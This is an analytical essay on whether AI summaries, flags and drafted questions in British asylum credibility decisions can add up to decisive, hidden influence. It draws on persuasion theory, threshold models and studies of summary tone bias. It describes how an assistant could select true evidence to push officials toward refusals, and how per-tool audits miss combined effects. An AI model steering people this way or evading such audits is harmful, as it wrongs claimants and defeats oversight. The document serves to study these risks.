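# Can splitting a judgment into minor AI subtasks hide decisive AI influence?

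## Small AI tasks inside a human judgment

Organisations that use AI in serious decisions often leave the decision to a person and give the AI smaller jobs, such as summarising a long file, marking inconsistent passages, or drafting follow-up questions. Each job is a subtask, meaning a bounded piece of work that informs a judgment without stating its conclusion. The decision-maker is the person who formally makes the judgment and answers for it. This arrangement looks safe because no subtask contains a verdict, but researchers and regulators disagree about whether several subtasks together can determine the verdict and whether anyone would notice.

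Suppose an official must decide whether to believe a woman claiming asylum. She says that police in her home country arrested her after a demonstration and held her for some weeks. She has almost no documents, so the claim rests on her own account. An AI summarizes the transcript of her interview, flags inconsistencies with her earlier written statement, and drafts questions for a second interview. The official reads the AI's output, questions the woman and makes the decision. The setting is realistic. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, gave all its asylum caseworkers an AI summarizer in April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* by the campaigning Open Rights Group.

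Officials have a lot of room for judgment on this question. In its credibility guidance, the Home Office (2023) told them to accept a material fact if it is more likely than not to be true, and gave them five indicators: sufficient detail, internal consistency, fit with country information, fit with other evidence, and plausibility. None of these is required, and officials must weigh everything "in the round". They may even reject a fact that would be credible in isolation because other parts of the account look weak. Doubt about one detail can therefore legitimately count against another, so a small change in how one detail looks can affect how officials judge the rest of the account.

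### What each subtask supplies and leaves out

Interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). A summary gives the official the outline of the claim and a sense of which parts matter. Suppose the woman put her release in March in her written statement and in April at the interview, but mentioned forty pages into the transcript that her cell had no window and she lost count of the days. One summary could report that she gave two dates for her release and another that she lost track of time in custody, and both would be accurate. An official who starts from either summary doesn't see the wording of the interview questions or whatever the summarizer treated as minor. Workplace AI tools often supply the first interpretation people rely on, according to *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026),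 a study of how the length of AI responses affects people's ability to find errors.

A flag can help the claimant by showing the official where to look. The Home Office's *Asylum interviews (accessible)* (2025) requires interviewers to let claimants explain contradictions, and says that a refusal resting on a contradiction nobody raised risks being flawed. But the flag doesn't explain what the discrepancy means. Herlihy and Turner (2015), in *Untested assumptions*, describe repeated interviews with refugees who had no motive to deceive. Peripheral details changed between interviews more than central ones did, and people with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and longer gaps between interviews, had more discrepancies. Two release dates are therefore weak evidence of lying, but an official who sees only the flag has no way to know that. A tool that looks only for inconsistencies is also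 one-sided. If the woman's description of the police station matches country reports, that counts in her favour under the indicators, but the tool doesn't flag it.

Draft questions differ because they help determine what evidence will exist. Affolter (2021), in *Regular matters*, gives an example from fieldwork in the Swiss asylum office, where no AI was involved. An Eritrean applicant, speaking freely, said that armed men had come to his home and beaten him, then left the family alone for "roughly 20 days to a month" before soldiers searched the house. When the caseworker later asked how much time had passed between the two visits, the applicant said two or three days. Confronted with the difference, he said that the 20 days referred to the time before he left town. The caseworker cited the contradiction as a reason for refusing the claim. On Affolter's reading, the questioning had both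 produced and revealed the contradiction. In another case, a senior caseworker told a trainee to ask an applicant what was in the letters he had carried for his father. The applicant had never asked, out of respect. The senior caseworker thought this illogical and "a strong argument" for the decision, but the argument existed only because someone had thought of the question.

These individual cases show how a question can create evidence, but not how often this happens. Evidence can also be missed because nobody asks for it. *An inspection of asylum casework August 2020 to May 2021*, by Britain's borders inspectorate (ICIBI), found that some officials did not probe enough in interviews, which made their decisions less likely to take full account of the material facts. The Home Office tells officials that they cannot dismiss an account for lack of detail if the interviewer never tried to bring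 the detail out. But this protection is hard to apply to questions that an assistant left off its list. An auditor can check a summary against the transcript, but the transcript doesn't show how the applicant would have answered a question that was never asked.

In the woman's case, the three subtasks can also build on each other. The summary mentions the two dates, the flag marks them, and the first drafted question asks her to explain them. If she gives a muddled answer, the file contains a poor explanation as well as a discrepancy. A reviewer could check the summary, the flag and the question separately and find nothing wrong with any of them.

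### Decisive influence, in one case and across a caseload

To say that the AI "influenced" the official in such a case is too vague to test. A sharper definition uses a counterfactual. Keep the case and the official fixed, and swap the assistant for another that is equally competent but has a different bias. If the outcome changes, the assistant had decisive influence. In symbols, write $D(c, o, a)$ for the decision that official $o$ reaches on case $c$ with assistant $a$. The influence is decisive when

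$$D(c, o, a) \neq D(c, o, b)$$

for some equally competent assistant $b$ with a different bias. (The European Union's AI Act uses a legal phrase of its own, "materially influence", which need not mean the same thing.)

The second assistant must be equally competent because, if it made more mistakes, a changed outcome would be evidence of those mistakes, not of bias. Two assistants can be equally accurate but choose different true sentences for the summary, or make the same number of errors in opposite directions. The comparison is with another assistant rather than no assistant because removing the AI would also change how long the official spends on the file and how tired she is by the end, and those effects would be mixed up with the effect of the tilt.

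Nobody can run this test on a single real case, since the official cannot decide the same claim twice with a fresh mind. Researchers approximate it by giving similar people different assistants and comparing the groups' rates of outcomes across many cases. Suppose officials would grant 500 of 1,000 claims with one assistant and 460 with the other. If everything else stays the same, the choice of assistant decided at least 40 claims. It may have decided far more, because grants that became refusals and refusals that became grants cancel out in the total. For the same reason, an unchanged rate does not rule out decisive influence. Researchers can use a difference in rates to establish that the assistant decided some claims, but not to identify which ones, so a refused claimant cannot tell from the totals whether hers was among them.

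Human assistants have biases too, and a clerk who prepares a file could meet this test for decisive influence just as an AI could. One difference is scale, because the biases of thirty clerks partly cancel, whereas one model brings the same bias to every file. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* notes that many people using one biased model could shift a whole population's position on a policy. Within a single file, a model that does all the subtasks may also have a shared bias, meaning that it tilts the summary, the flags and the questions in the same direction.

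### When influence becomes steering

Decisive AI influence can be good. If an AI points out a real contradiction that the official missed and the claimant cannot explain, it changes the outcome and may well improve it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a tool that helps people check whether requests for default judgments, which courts can give against defendants who fail to respond, meet the legal requirements. The researchers measured how well reviewers identified invalid cases on each of seven requirements. With the tool, precision (the share of rejections that were right) rose or held steady on all seven, and recall (the share of invalid cases caught) did so on six. People using the tool were also more accurate than either unaided reviewers or the tool alone, so they were apparently doing more than copying it.

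Steering means moving outcomes in a direction that the merits of the cases do not justify, whether or not anyone intends it. This is broader than manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. A summarizer that picked up a suspicious tone from old refusal letters could steer outcomes without targeting anyone.

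Steering is harder to demonstrate than decisive influence, because it requires knowing the merits of the case. A reviewer can check whether a default judgment met its requirements. In an asylum case, a reviewer usually cannot establish what happened in a distant police station, and if the case is close, two careful officials might defend opposite outcomes. A consistent pattern is better evidence of steering than any one decision. If swapping one AI assistant for another moves many close cases the same way, the merits cannot explain the difference, because they were identical under both. At least one assistant was then influencing outcomes for some other reason, even if nobody can say which.

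### How a subtask can change a judgment

A framing effect, one of three psychological effects that come up throughout the research, is a change in judgment caused by how the same facts are presented, as with the two accurate summaries of the woman's release. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) argues that experts can spot a wrong suggestion without noticing a shift in how they understand the problem. Requarth writes that someone can reject every suggestion and "still walk away thinking about different questions".

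Anchoring is the pull of a first number, impression or draft on the judgment that follows. Requarth describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and higher rolls led to harsher sentences. In another, manipulated listing prices influenced estate agents as much as students, but the agents mostly denied it.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads people to miss problems and to take wrong actions. For example, an official may skim the pages without flags, or doubt a claimant because of a mistaken flag. In a study of 50 mammogram readers that Requarth cites, the six most skilled got worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. A related term, overreliance, means accepting AI output more often than its accuracy warrants.

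In AI safety research, scalable oversight refers to methods, often AI-assisted, that let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. One such method is task decomposition, which breaks a hard question into easier ones and combines the answers. So some researchers propose splitting up a judgment to keep people in control of AI, which is nearly the opposite of the worry in the asylum example.

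### Hidden from whom?

AI can influence decision-makers without their noticing. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports experiments in which people worked with accurate, biased and noisy algorithms. The biased algorithm made them more biased by about as much as the accurate one made them more accurate. Yet participants said the accurate algorithm influenced them more than the biased one, whose influence they rated about the same as the noisy one's. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in which people wrote about political questions with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most were unaware of the bias or its effect. Neither task much resembles a professional reading a case file, but both results are good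 reason to distrust people's reports that they weren't influenced.

An auditor who tests each AI tool separately can miss their combined influence. She checks that the summary is accurate, the flags mark real discrepancies and the questions are politely worded, and she passes each tool. If the tools' biases matter only when all three favor the same outcome, separate tests will not find the problem. The Home Office, for instance, piloted its summarizer and its AI policy search tool in different units, so neither pilot could measure their combined effect.

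The person affected may not know that an AI was involved. Asylum claimants in Britain are not told when AI summarizes their case, according to the Open Rights Group. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, notes that claimants may correct the interview record but may not see the summary made from it. Disclosure would fix this and let a claimant challenge a bad summary, but it would not help the official notice a shift in her own judgment.

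### Who is deciding?

On one view, the official in the example remains fully in charge. She can open the transcript, ignore a flag, or replace a question with her own. She is legally responsible, and officials relied on prepared files long before AI. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the British minister Norris (2026) takes roughly this position, saying that officials cannot use the summarizer to decide a claim and must read all the evidence before deciding.

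The opposing view is that whoever prepares the material shapes the decision, because people choose among the options and issues in front of them. The Open Rights Group says that the Home Office tools "can filter, reframe or omit facts relevant to a decision". *Atria Dawn* (2026) examined who proposed and who selected the options in AI-assisted projects, a different kind of work, and its findings can fit both views. People made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods or parameters, but in the most common pattern, which accounted for 55.4% of those decisions, the AI proposed and a person selected. Those figures don't measure how often different proposals would have led to a different choice, which is the test of decisive influence.

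The practical disagreement is largely about whether busy officials read the full file and, if they do, whether that undoes the effect of reading the summary first. Illingworth describes the summary as what the decision-maker "actually reads", while Norris says that officials are required to read everything. Both could be right, since officials who are required to read 50 pages may not read them, or may not read them with an open mind. Even a conscientious official who reads every page sees only the answers to questions that somebody asked.

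## Formal models of how small influences add up

Researchers can rerun a mathematical model of an asylum decision with a different AI assistant, which they can't do with a real decision. Such models help work out what must be true for several weak influences to change an outcome, and how large the change could be. They don't establish how strongly a real summary affects a real official.

### Three small shifts and a threshold

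Suppose the official is 62% confident that the woman's account is true, and grants any claim when more than 50% confident in it. (This leaves out claims that are credible but fail on legal grounds.) Log-odds are a convenient scale here because independent pieces of evidence add on it. The odds of something with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 62% therefore means odds of about 1.63 to 1 and log-odds of about 0.49, while a probability of 50% means log-odds of zero.

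Suppose each of the three subtasks lowers the official's log-odds by 0.2. Each then has the same weak effect as evidence that is 1.22 times as likely to turn up if the account is false as if it is true. Near 50%, this lowers the official's probability by about five percentage points.

| Output the official has seen | Log-odds | Confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 62% | Grant |
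| Summary | 0.29 | 57% | Grant |
| Summary and flag | 0.09 | 52% | Grant |
| Summary, flag and questions | −0.11 | 47% | Refuse |

If a reviewer adds any one or two of these tools to an otherwise neutral file, the claim is granted. With the full set, the claim is refused, but neutralizing any one tool turns the refusal into a grant. So whether the flag "made the difference" depends on what else was in place. AI safety researchers worry about a related problem, obfuscated arguments, in which a long argument contains a flaw that nobody can locate. In the asylum case there may be no flaw to locate, because each output can be accurate.

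Across a whole caseload the picture is smoother. Suppose that the officials' unaided log-odds follow a normal distribution centered on the threshold, with a standard deviation of 1.5. That is a hard caseload: in about a third of claims the official is between 35% and 65% confident. A downward shift of 0.2 flips exactly those claims whose log-odds lay between 0 and 0.2, and their share is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.2}{1.5}\right) - \Phi(0) \approx 0.053,$$

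where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One tilted subtask therefore flips about 5% of cases. Three of them shift the log-odds by 0.6 and flip about 15%. The woman's claim flips only at the third step, but other claimants start closer to the line, and for some of them the summary alone is enough.

Decisive influence is measured by comparing assistants with each other, which makes the figure larger. The assistant that lowers log-odds by 0.6 and an equally competent one that raises them by 0.6 would produce different decisions in every claim whose unaided log-odds lie between −0.6 and 0.6, which is 31% of the caseload.

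These totals depend on the shifts all going the same way. If each shift goes up or down at random, independently of the others and of those in other cases, all three agree in only a quarter of cases. In the rest, two cancel and leave a single step of 0.2. The share of flipped cases is then about 8% ($0.25 \times 15.5 + 0.75 \times 5.3$, in percent). Half of these flips help the claimant and half hurt her, so the overall grant rate does not change. The gap between same-direction and random shifts widens with the number of subtasks, because the total of same-direction shifts grows in proportion to that number, while the typical total of random shifts grows only in proportion to its square root. With ten subtasks, same-direction shifts flip 41% of cases and random ones about 12%.

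The combined effect of random tilts depends heavily on whether chance sets their direction once for each tool or anew for each case. Suppose an agency buys its three tools from three suppliers, and each tool has a random but permanent tilt. There is a one in four chance that all three tilt the same way, which would shift the agency's entire caseload by 15%. Buying from different suppliers lowers the expected shift, but it doesn't make the shifts cancel within one agency the way case-by-case noise does.

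The same arithmetic affects whether an audit would detect the influence. Suppose an auditor randomly assigns claims to officials with either a neutral tool or a tilted one and compares the grant rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, she needs about 1,400 claims in each group if she tests a single tool, but only about 160 if she tests all three together. An agency that runs a small audit of each tool could easily pass all three, even though an audit of the same size on the combined set would probably detect the problem.

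The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration, and experiments are needed to find out whether real summaries and flags have effects of that size. The official in the model is also rather gullible, since she absorbs every shift and never asks why the file looks the way it does.

### Selection without falsehood

A suspicious official is harder to influence, but economists have shown that even a perfectly rational one can be influenced. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to rule correctly. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. He must then report the result honestly, whatever it is, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation and why.

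A judge faces 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. Without an investigation she acquits everyone, because each defendant is more likely to be innocent than guilty. If an investigation reveals the whole truth, she convicts 30. The prosecutor gets the most convictions by designing an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. The judge knows that half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, so she puts each one's chance of guilt at exactly 50%. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she settles ties in the prosecutor's favor, so she convicts all 60, even though she knows that 70 of the 100 defendants are innocent.

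Nobody has deceived the judge. A rational judge's beliefs must average out to what she believed at the start, and here they do: $0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. But while her belief can change gradually, her decision switches from acquittal to conviction at 50%, and the prosecutor exploits this by making her just sure enough to convict. Without an investigation, she would have been right in 70 cases out of 100, wrongly freeing 30 guilty people. The prosecutor's investigation gives her real information, but she is still right in only 70 cases, and her 30 mistakes are now convictions of innocent people.

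The same method works on the asylum official. Suppose that 62 of 100 claims like the woman's are true, and that an assistant is built to produce refusals. It could give an adverse report on all 38 false claims and on 38 of the true ones, and a clean report on the remaining 24. An adverse report would leave the official 50% confident that the claim is true, which is not enough for her to grant it. She would refuse 76 of the 100 claims, even though she knows that 62 are true and would have granted all of them without the reports.

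This is better treated as an upper bound than as a forecast. A summarizer may have no aim of producing refusals, and a bias it picked up by accident would rarely fall at the most damaging point. The prosecutor also controls everything the judge learns. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that he gains at least as much as a sender could from a rational receiver under other rules of communication, including rules that let the sender lie or stay silent.

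Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor commits to his method in advance and cannot adjust it after seeing the result. This seems strange for a lawyer but fits software fairly well. Their examples of such commitment include a school with a coarse grading policy, and a fixed summarizer that processes thousands of files is more like that school than like a lawyer. But unlike the judge, who knows the prosecutor's method, the official does not know the summarizer's policy. She can't work out how often a true claim gets an adverse summary, so she doesn't know how much such a summary should worry her. Depending on what she assumes, it may sway her more or less than the prosecutor's evidence sways the judge.

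*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses this theory to build a benchmark of how well language models persuade, and notes that the best strategy is often partial transparency. Every summary is only partially transparent, so an official can't treat omissions alone as a warning sign.

Wording can add to the influence of selecting evidence. In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) extend the model so that the sender first chooses a framing, which shifts the receiver's starting belief, possibly irrationally. The receiver then updates that belief normally on the evidence. The paper proves that a tiny change in framing can make the sender's payoff jump if the evidence policy stays fixed. In the prosecutor's case, if an opening remark leaves the judge at 29% instead of 30%, an incriminating result raises her belief in guilt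 only to 49%, and convictions fall from 60 to zero. For the asylum official, a slightly different opening paragraph could matter a great deal in a batch of very similar close cases, and hardly at all elsewhere.

Dütting and colleagues also show that finding even a nearly optimal framing for a fixed evidence policy is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. This is somewhat reassuring about deliberate manipulation through framing alone, but less so about accidents, since a summarizer can have a damaging tone even if nobody searched for one.

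### When the summary is the only route to the decision

If the official reads only the summary, there is a hard limit on what she can do with the rest of the file. Write $F$ for the file, $S$ for the summary and $D$ for the decision. If the file affects the decision only through the summary, the three form a chain, $F \to S \to D$. A standard theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, then applies:

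$$I(F;D) \le I(F;S).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one can learn about one thing from another. The decision cannot reflect anything about the file that the summary does not. Suppose two women each gave two release dates. One explained, forty pages into her transcript, that she lost count of the days in a windowless cell, and the other had no explanation. If both summaries report only the two dates, and nothing else reaches the official, both women have the same chance of refusal. The official's experience and goodwill make no difference, because she cannot tell the women apart.

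Under the inequality, a summary can still be very short without losing anything that matters, because a yes-or-no decision contains at most one bit of information. If a summarizer were always right about credibility, one word would be enough. Compression steers the decision only if the omissions favor one side more than the merits justify. The inequality does rule out repairing a loss later, which undercuts the argument that a skilled person at the end of the process will catch earlier errors.

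The official can recover what the summary left out only if information reaches her by another route. She might open the transcript, remember the interview she conducted, or get a letter from the woman's lawyer quoting the passage about the cell. The AI's flags can also add missing information if the tool computes them from the full transcript, but not if it computes them from the summary. Even then, the inequality still applies to the summary, flags and questions taken together. If one model produced all three and consistently treats remarks about prison conditions as minor, adding outputs will not restore the detail about the windowless cell.

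A little independent information can help a lot. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that their judge, on seeing an incriminating result, would gain from even a little more evidence, because she is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Suppose her own check clears one in five innocent defendants and no guilty ones. It clears six of the 30 innocent people with incriminating results, so she convicts 54 people instead of 60 and is right in 76 cases instead of 70.

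But if the prosecutor knows about the check beforehand, he can loosen his investigation so that it incriminates, on average, 37.5 innocent people per hundred defendants instead of 30. The judge's check clears 7.5 of them, which leaves 30, so she again convicts 60 defendants and decides 70 cases correctly. Independent checks therefore keep their value against an assistant whose tilt stays fixed, but can lose all of it against a sender who adapts to them. An accidental tilt in a summarizer stays fixed, at least until someone retunes the summarizer on the decisions that officials make with it.

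### Choosing the questions

The second interview adds evidence that was never in the file, and the assistant influences this stage through the questions it drafts. The closest formal work is about committees. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) studied what someone can achieve by controlling only the agenda. The problem came up at their flying club, which had to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. A few hundred possible fleets were still under consideration, members had strong and conflicting opinions, and Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that within some range of circumstances, controlling the agenda appears to be enough to control a group's decision, though they did not yet know the limits of that range.

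For example, suppose three members are choosing among three fleets. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. By two votes to one, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the chair puts A against B and then the winner against C, the club buys C. If she starts with B against C, it buys A. Whichever fleet she holds back for the final vote wins, even though the members' rankings stay the same.

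An agenda setter's power has limits even in committees. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes a large theoretical literature in which the agenda setter is nearly a dictator if everyone votes sincerely, but has considerably less power if members vote strategically, taking later rounds into account. The paper adds that this literature considered only one special type of agenda. When the theory includes all the types that common parliamentary practice allows, agendas regain some influence even over strategic voters.

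Very little of this applies to a single consistent judge. The trick with the fleets requires a cycle of preferences, and a person with a stable ranking has none. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she ends up with A in any order. The log-odds of the evidence are also a sum, so a consistent official who hears the same answers in a different order reaches the same conclusion.

Another result about groups applies better here. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a three-judge court that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

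| Question for the court | First judge | Second judge | Third judge | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a binding contract exist? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the defendant break it? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must he pay? | No | No | Yes | No |

The defendant wins if the judges vote on liability, but loses if they vote on the two underlying issues and let the answers settle liability. The choice of which questions to put to the vote therefore decides the case, even though every judge has reasoned correctly. In another of List and Pettit's examples, the conflict arises even when the group is unanimous. Three workers all oppose giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device, but each of the three premises that would justify it (that the danger is serious, that the device works, and that the loss of pay is bearable) has a majority of two to one. List and Pettit call this problem the discursive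 dilemma. Their theorem generalizes it by showing that no procedure that meets some fairly undemanding conditions can turn every set of consistent individual judgments into a consistent collective one.

One person can run into the same problem alone. Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, consider someone who thinks three situations equally likely. In each situation, a different one of the claims $p$, $q$ and $r$ is false and the other two are true. She is therefore two-thirds confident in each claim and certain that they are not all true. If she accepts whatever she finds more likely than not, she will accept $p$, $q$ and $r$ individually but deny that all three hold. The three situations correspond to the three voters.

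An official filling in a form is in a similar position. Suppose the drafted questions split the woman's account into three: whether she attended the demonstration, whether the police arrested her, and whether they held her for weeks. The official is 75% confident of each. If she answers "yes" to all three and lets those findings settle the matter, she grants the claim. If she instead answers a single question about whether the whole account is true, and treats the three parts as independent, her confidence is $0.75^3$, or 42%, and she refuses the claim, even though her opinion of the evidence is the same.

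But independence is a strong assumption. A woman who is truthful about the arrest is probably truthful about the detention too. If she is realistically either truthful throughout or lying throughout, the official's confidence in the whole account is also 75%, and both forms lead to a grant. The form's layout affects the decision mainly when parts of an account could be true or false separately.

Dietrich and List prove that, apart from limiting cases, no rule for turning degrees of belief into yes-or-no beliefs can meet four conditions together: the rule always works, its results are consistent and complete, it preserves certainty, and whether someone accepts a claim depends only on their confidence in that claim. They think dropping the last condition is one of the less painful options. British asylum guidance in effect drops it by having officials weigh all the evidence together, which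 lets a bias in one detail affect how they judge the others.

Recording a separate finding for each fact can keep small shifts from changing the outcome. Suppose the official is 62% confident of each of three facts, and each subtask lowers her confidence in a different one. Her confidence in each falls to 57%, so she still records "yes" for all three, and the file shows no trace of the shifts. In the threshold model, the three shifts flipped the claim because they all affected one overall judgment. Separate findings don't always prevent this, since a fact that starts at 51% would flip after a single shift.

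Consistency protects least when different questions produce different evidence. In the Swiss case of the letters that an applicant had carried for his father, a perfectly consistent caseworker's decision would have depended on whether anyone asked the question, but not on whether it came early or late in the interview. This is the same problem as with the prosecutor, who gets his extra convictions by choosing what to investigate.

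### When the steps add up and when they cancel

In these models, small influences add up most easily when the subtasks share a bias, many cases lie near the threshold, and the official does not independently review the file. Each of these conditions is open to a serious objection.

A shared bias makes the shifts point the same way, but an official who knows that one model produced all three outputs has a reason to give them less weight. If the summary, the flag and the draft question all come from the same pair of release dates, they are a single piece of evidence. A rational official would then lower her log-odds by 0.2 only once, arrive at 57% and grant the claim.

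The reply is that people often fail to do this. Economists call the failure correlation neglect, and Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, work out what it allows. Their receiver handles any single signal perfectly but treats several signals as independent when they are not. In an appendix, Levy and colleagues give the formula for where she ends up. If her starting belief is $p$ and the signals taken one at a time would have led her to $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_m$, her final belief is proportional to

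$$\frac{\mu_1 \mu_2 \cdots \mu_m}{p^{\,m-1}},$$

with the matching expression for the opposite possibility. Put in a starting belief of 62% and three signals that would each have led to 57%, and the result is 47%. This is the refusal from the threshold model, and here the official has reached it by counting one discrepancy three times.

Levy and colleagues prove that a sender with an unlimited number of signals can bring such a receiver to any belief the sender chooses. In the prosecutor's case, suppose a test incriminates every guilty defendant and 95% of innocent ones. An incriminating result moves the judge's belief in guilt only from 30% to 31%. But if the prosecutor submits the same result 17 times under different headings, and the judge counts each as new evidence, her belief rises to just above 50% and she convicts. The prosecutor then gets convictions in 96.5% of cases, against at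 most 60% with a rational judge. Three subtasks are far fewer than 17, and an official would surely notice 17 copies of one lab report. But the official may be slower to notice that a summary, a flag and a question repeat each other, because they look like different kinds of work.

*Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) cites three experimental papers to support the view that people tend to underestimate or ignore correlation between signals. Telling officials which passage each output is based on could plausibly reduce this error. Correcting for the assistant's tilt is harder. An official who knew that her assistant lowered her log-odds by 0.6 could add 0.6 back, but someone who has only worked with one assistant has nothing to compare it with.

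The shifts flip only cases near the threshold, and two careful officials could have disagreed about those anyway, which somewhat reduces what is at stake. Few cases may be that close. If the caseload has the same spread but is centered at log-odds of 3, where the official is about 95% confident in a typical claim, three shifts flip only 3% of cases. But a shared tilt moves every case in the same direction, so its effects don't cancel across a caseload as disagreements between officials partly do. In the original example, the tilt removes about 155 grants from every 1,000 claims and adds none, even if each of those refusals would be defensible on its own.

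The strongest objection is that officials take an independent look at the evidence. British officials must read all of it before deciding, as the minister Norris told Parliament. The summary and the flags are both computed from the file, so a perfectly consistent official who has read and understood the file should reach the same final belief with or without them, however tilted they are. Full reading would therefore remove two of the three shifts, and the woman would get her grant at 57%. Theחthird shift would remain, because reading the file cannot supply answers to questions that nobody asked.

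Real readers may fall short of this in two ways. First, they may not update consistently. Under plain correlation neglect, the order of the signals doesn't matter, but it does matter for the receiver in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), who misjudges even a single piece of evidence. Such an official may reach a different conclusion if she reads the summary first than if she reads it last. Second, reading takes effort. In *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, Dall'Ara (2024) models a receiver who takes in information only if she makes an effort to attend to it. What the sender offers her then affects whether she makes that effort, as well as what she does afterwards. If a clear summary makes the transcript seem redundant, she could be less likely to read the transcript closely enough to correct the summary's errors.

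A sensible compromise would be for officials to reread the full file only when a case looks close. Suppose they do so whenever their confidence after seeing the AI's output is between 45% and 55%, and that rereading completely undoes the tilt. They would reopen about 10% of files. The three shifts flipped 15.5% of cases, and officials would recover about 5 percentage points of these. They would miss the other 10.5 because the tilt pushed those claims below 45%, where they no longer look close. If officials knew that the tilt ran against claimants, they could instead reopen every refusal where their confidence was between 35% and 50%. They would then reread about 16% of files and recover every flipped case.

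## Experiments on AI summaries

In the threshold model, each AI output shifted the official's judgment by 0.2 log-odds, a figure chosen only for illustration. A real summary can influence her only if it reads differently from the file and the difference affects her judgment. Researchers have measured both steps, but mostly with product reviews, news interviews and health controversies, and with members of the public as readers.

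### How often summaries change the tone of their source

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had six language models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled every source and every summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the source's in 26.4% of cases on average. Depending on the model, the rate was between 15% and 35% for reviews and between 22% and 46% for interviews.

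Some of this is measurement error. When Alessa and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 500 reviews, its ratings matched the customers' own star ratings 92% of the time. If its mistakes on a review and on the summary were independent, the two labels would differ for about 15% of perfectly faithful summaries, which is roughly the rate for the best models on reviews. That estimate is probably too high, because GPT-4o-mini is likely to mislabel a mixed review in both versions. Still, I would not draw strong conclusions from the lowest rates.

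A changed label also doesn't always mean a bad summary. In one example from the paper, a customer calls a tablet "fun" and "useful" but complains about its storage, battery and speakers, and decides to return it. GPT-4o-mini labeled the review neutral but labeled GPT-3.5's summary of it negative. The summary left out that the customer still enjoyed the tablet most of the time, but reported the decision to return it. Some readers would call the summary a fair account of a disappointed customer.

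For steering, the direction of the changes matters more than their number. Alessa and colleagues published a breakdown for four of the models, and adding up its entries gives the share of summaries that were more negative or more positive than their source:

| Model | Reviews: more negative | Reviews: more positive | Interviews: more negative | Interviews: more positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 8.1% | 7.9% | 10.6% | 14.2% |
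| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.3% | 7.6% | 10.1% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.0% | 6.5% | 10.3% | 11.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 23.8% | 10.7% | 9.8% | 16.4% |

For the first three models, the changes nearly canceled out on reviews and leaned slightly positive on interviews. Phi-3-mini clearly made reviews more negative and interviews more positive. An agency therefore can't learn how a summarizer will tilt asylum transcripts by testing it on another kind of text. Most of the changes were mild, into or out of the neutral category. Reversals between positive and negative made up less than 1% of interview summaries and between 1.6% and 4% of review summaries.

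The study provides less evidence about omissions, because Alessa and colleagues didn't count missing facts. Instead, they split each source into thirds and used a standard numerical measure of similarity in meaning to compare each third with the summary. They called a summary biased toward the beginning if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05 (on a scale where 1 means identical). About 10% of summaries met this test. That is some reason to worry that a summary will leave out a detail forty pages into a transcript, but the measure can't show whether any particular detail was included. Summaries may also match the beginning more closely because the openings of reviews and interviews contain more of the substance.

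Peer reviewers objected that summarizing always involves choosing what to emphasize, and that the paper had no human summarizers for comparison. Alessa and colleagues agreed that their study doesn't show whether the models are better or worse than people, but replied that what matters for deployment is whether the models' own error rates are acceptable. The missing human baseline is not a big problem for the question of decisive influence, since the relevant comparison is between assistants, and the figures show that different models alter the same texts at quite different rates.

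Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways to fix the problem, but those that improved one measure often worsened another. Making Llama-3-8B give each third of a review equal space improved its overall coverage, but the share of summaries biased toward the beginning of the review rose from 7% to 15%. Simply telling the same model to be unbiased and cover everything raised that share to 23% and made changes of tone slightly more common.

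### Newer models

Most of those models were small or old even in 2025. The two newest, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, changed the tone of interviews more often (46% and 42% of the time) than the other four, so newer models were not necessarily more faithful.

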